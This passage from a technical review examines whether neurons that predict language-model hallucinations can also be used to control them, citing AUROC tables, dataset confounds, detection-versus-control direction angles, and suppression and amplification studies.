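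A simple model explains why random sets catch up. Suppose each neuron's activity is slightly higher before false answers, by d standard deviations, and the neurons' random variation is independent. Averaging K neurons then gives

AUROC = Φ(d√K / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If d is 0.6 for selected neurons, four of them reach an AUROC of 0.80. If d is only 0.3 for random neurons, it takes 16 of them to reach the same score. In a real model, neurons share much of their variation, so adding more eventually stops helping, and the selected and random sets level off at similar scores.

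Cavus and colleagues found direct evidence of this duplication. Of the 22 H-Neurons they selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one other neuron. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a small change in the training data can change which one is kept. Suppressing the selected neuron leaves the others active.

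#### Medical questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons could be used to predict and control hallucinations in three medical models and a general-purpose Llama model. They used four sets of medical questions and counted wrong answers as hallucinations. Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference had almost disappeared at 300 neurons.

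The next table shows their AUROCs for selected neurons and for 500 random neurons from the same layer. The last column, calculated from the number of errors in each dataset, gives the AUROC of a detector whose only input is the dataset a question came from.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
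| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.67 |

In two of the medical models, knowing which dataset a question came from would predict errors almost as well as the neurons did. Meditron got 74% of the questions in one exam dataset wrong, but only 5% of those in a dataset of automatically generated questions about research papers. A detector using almost any few hundred neurons could probably distinguish an exam question from one about a research paper. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested Meditron's detector within a single exam dataset, it scored only 0.58 or 0.61. Llama's detector scored at least 0.785 within every dataset, so it must have detected more than the source of the question.

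The control test changed activations in the layer that had best predicted errors, using a held-out fifth of the questions. Changing selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so the selected neurons may have had a slightly larger effect. But a larger change in output doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, and stronger interventions didn't make the models reliably more or less accurate.

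Targeted changes showed no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting one. For example, Llama gave only 89 false answers to the generated questions, which left about 18 in the held-out fifth. The exam datasets produced far more false answers, so their null results are more convincing. Each intervention changed a single layer, and changing several at once might work better.

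### Why prediction and control come apart

A neuron's activity can predict an error without causing it. For example, a neuron that responds to unfamiliar place names would often be active when a model is about to give the wrong capital of Tanzania, because models make more mistakes about places that rarely appear in their training data. Switching the neuron off wouldn't supply the correct answer, Dodoma.

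The same point applies to directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. A linear detector reads the model's internal state along one direction. For small changes, the output is also most sensitive to changes along one direction, which need not be the same. If the angle between them is θ, then moving the state along the detector's direction achieves this share of the largest possible effect for a change of that size:

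share of the largest effect = cos θ

The share is 100% when the directions coincide, 50% at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. A detector can therefore be perfect even when pushing along its direction does not change the answer.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone and Ettorre, 2026) compared the directions that detect a behavior with those that control it, across several behaviors. One direction both detected and changed output format, meaning whether the model produced clean JSON (a data format) or wrapped it in extra formatting marks. The two directions differed for refusals in a small Gemma model. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees toward the control direction produced refusals in 73% of cases for one new category of entity and 60% for another. But the angle between the directions didn't predict which behaviors could be controlled, so it can't fully explain why some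 could be and others couldn't.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested the effect of changing features, which are learned directions in a model's internal state. Changing features that mattered only to the detector altered the detector's output but not the model's behavior. Changing a smaller group of features altered both. So some of the features a detector uses can be useful targets, but the detector's weights alone don't identify which ones.

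*Darkness Visible* found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small whose activity reliably indicates which other neurons in the layer are active. But setting this neuron to zero changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%.

Suppressing neurons chosen for their effect on the answer can change accuracy much more. *Truth Neurons* used integrated gradients to find neurons that favor the true answer over the false one in two-option questions from TruthfulQA. Suppressing 37 of them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while suppressing 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, however, suppressing 655 neurons selected the same way lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

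These results show that a small set of neurons can matter for accuracy, but suppressing them causes errors instead of correcting them. Suppression could correct an error only if the neurons were preventing the model from giving a correct answer that was already fairly likely. The function-word neurons in GPT-2's last layer may be an example, since suppressing them made correct answers more likely. However, they were selected for their influence on factual answers, not for predicting errors.

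### Can amplification bring out an answer the model already knows?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model never learned from facts it learned but can't recall when asked directly. In principle, amplifying the right neurons could help with recall, but it couldn't supply a fact the model never learned. H-Neurons are identified using questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, and many of those questions may concern facts it never learned.

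Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, argue that amplifying neurons helps mainly when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. They tested GPT-2 models on 12 tasks in arithmetic, poetry, coding and logic. For each task, they selected neurons that were more active on the task than on neutral text and multiplied their activations by 1.1 to 2.4. On the five tasks where the correct answer's initial probability was below 7%, that probability rose by an average of 28% in relative terms. On the other seven, the gain rarely exceeded 7%.

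This is weak evidence about factual errors, because none of the tasks was factual question answering and the study had no random-neuron control. The gains were also small in absolute terms, since the arithmetic answers started at 0.3% to 2.6%, and a 28% increase raises even the highest to only 3.3%.

Part of the pattern also follows from measuring relative change. If an intervention raises the correct answer's logit by 0.25, a probability of 2% becomes 2.6%, a gain of 28%, while 50% becomes 56%, a gain of 12%. Random neurons that raised the logit by the same amount would produce the same difference. The coding tasks gained about 3% from starting probabilities of 32% to 51%, which is less than this arithmetic predicts, so amplification may really be less effective when a model is already confident. Testing this for facts with Akhtar and colleagues' method would require questions with known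 answers, equally active random neurons, and a count of how often the top answer becomes correct.
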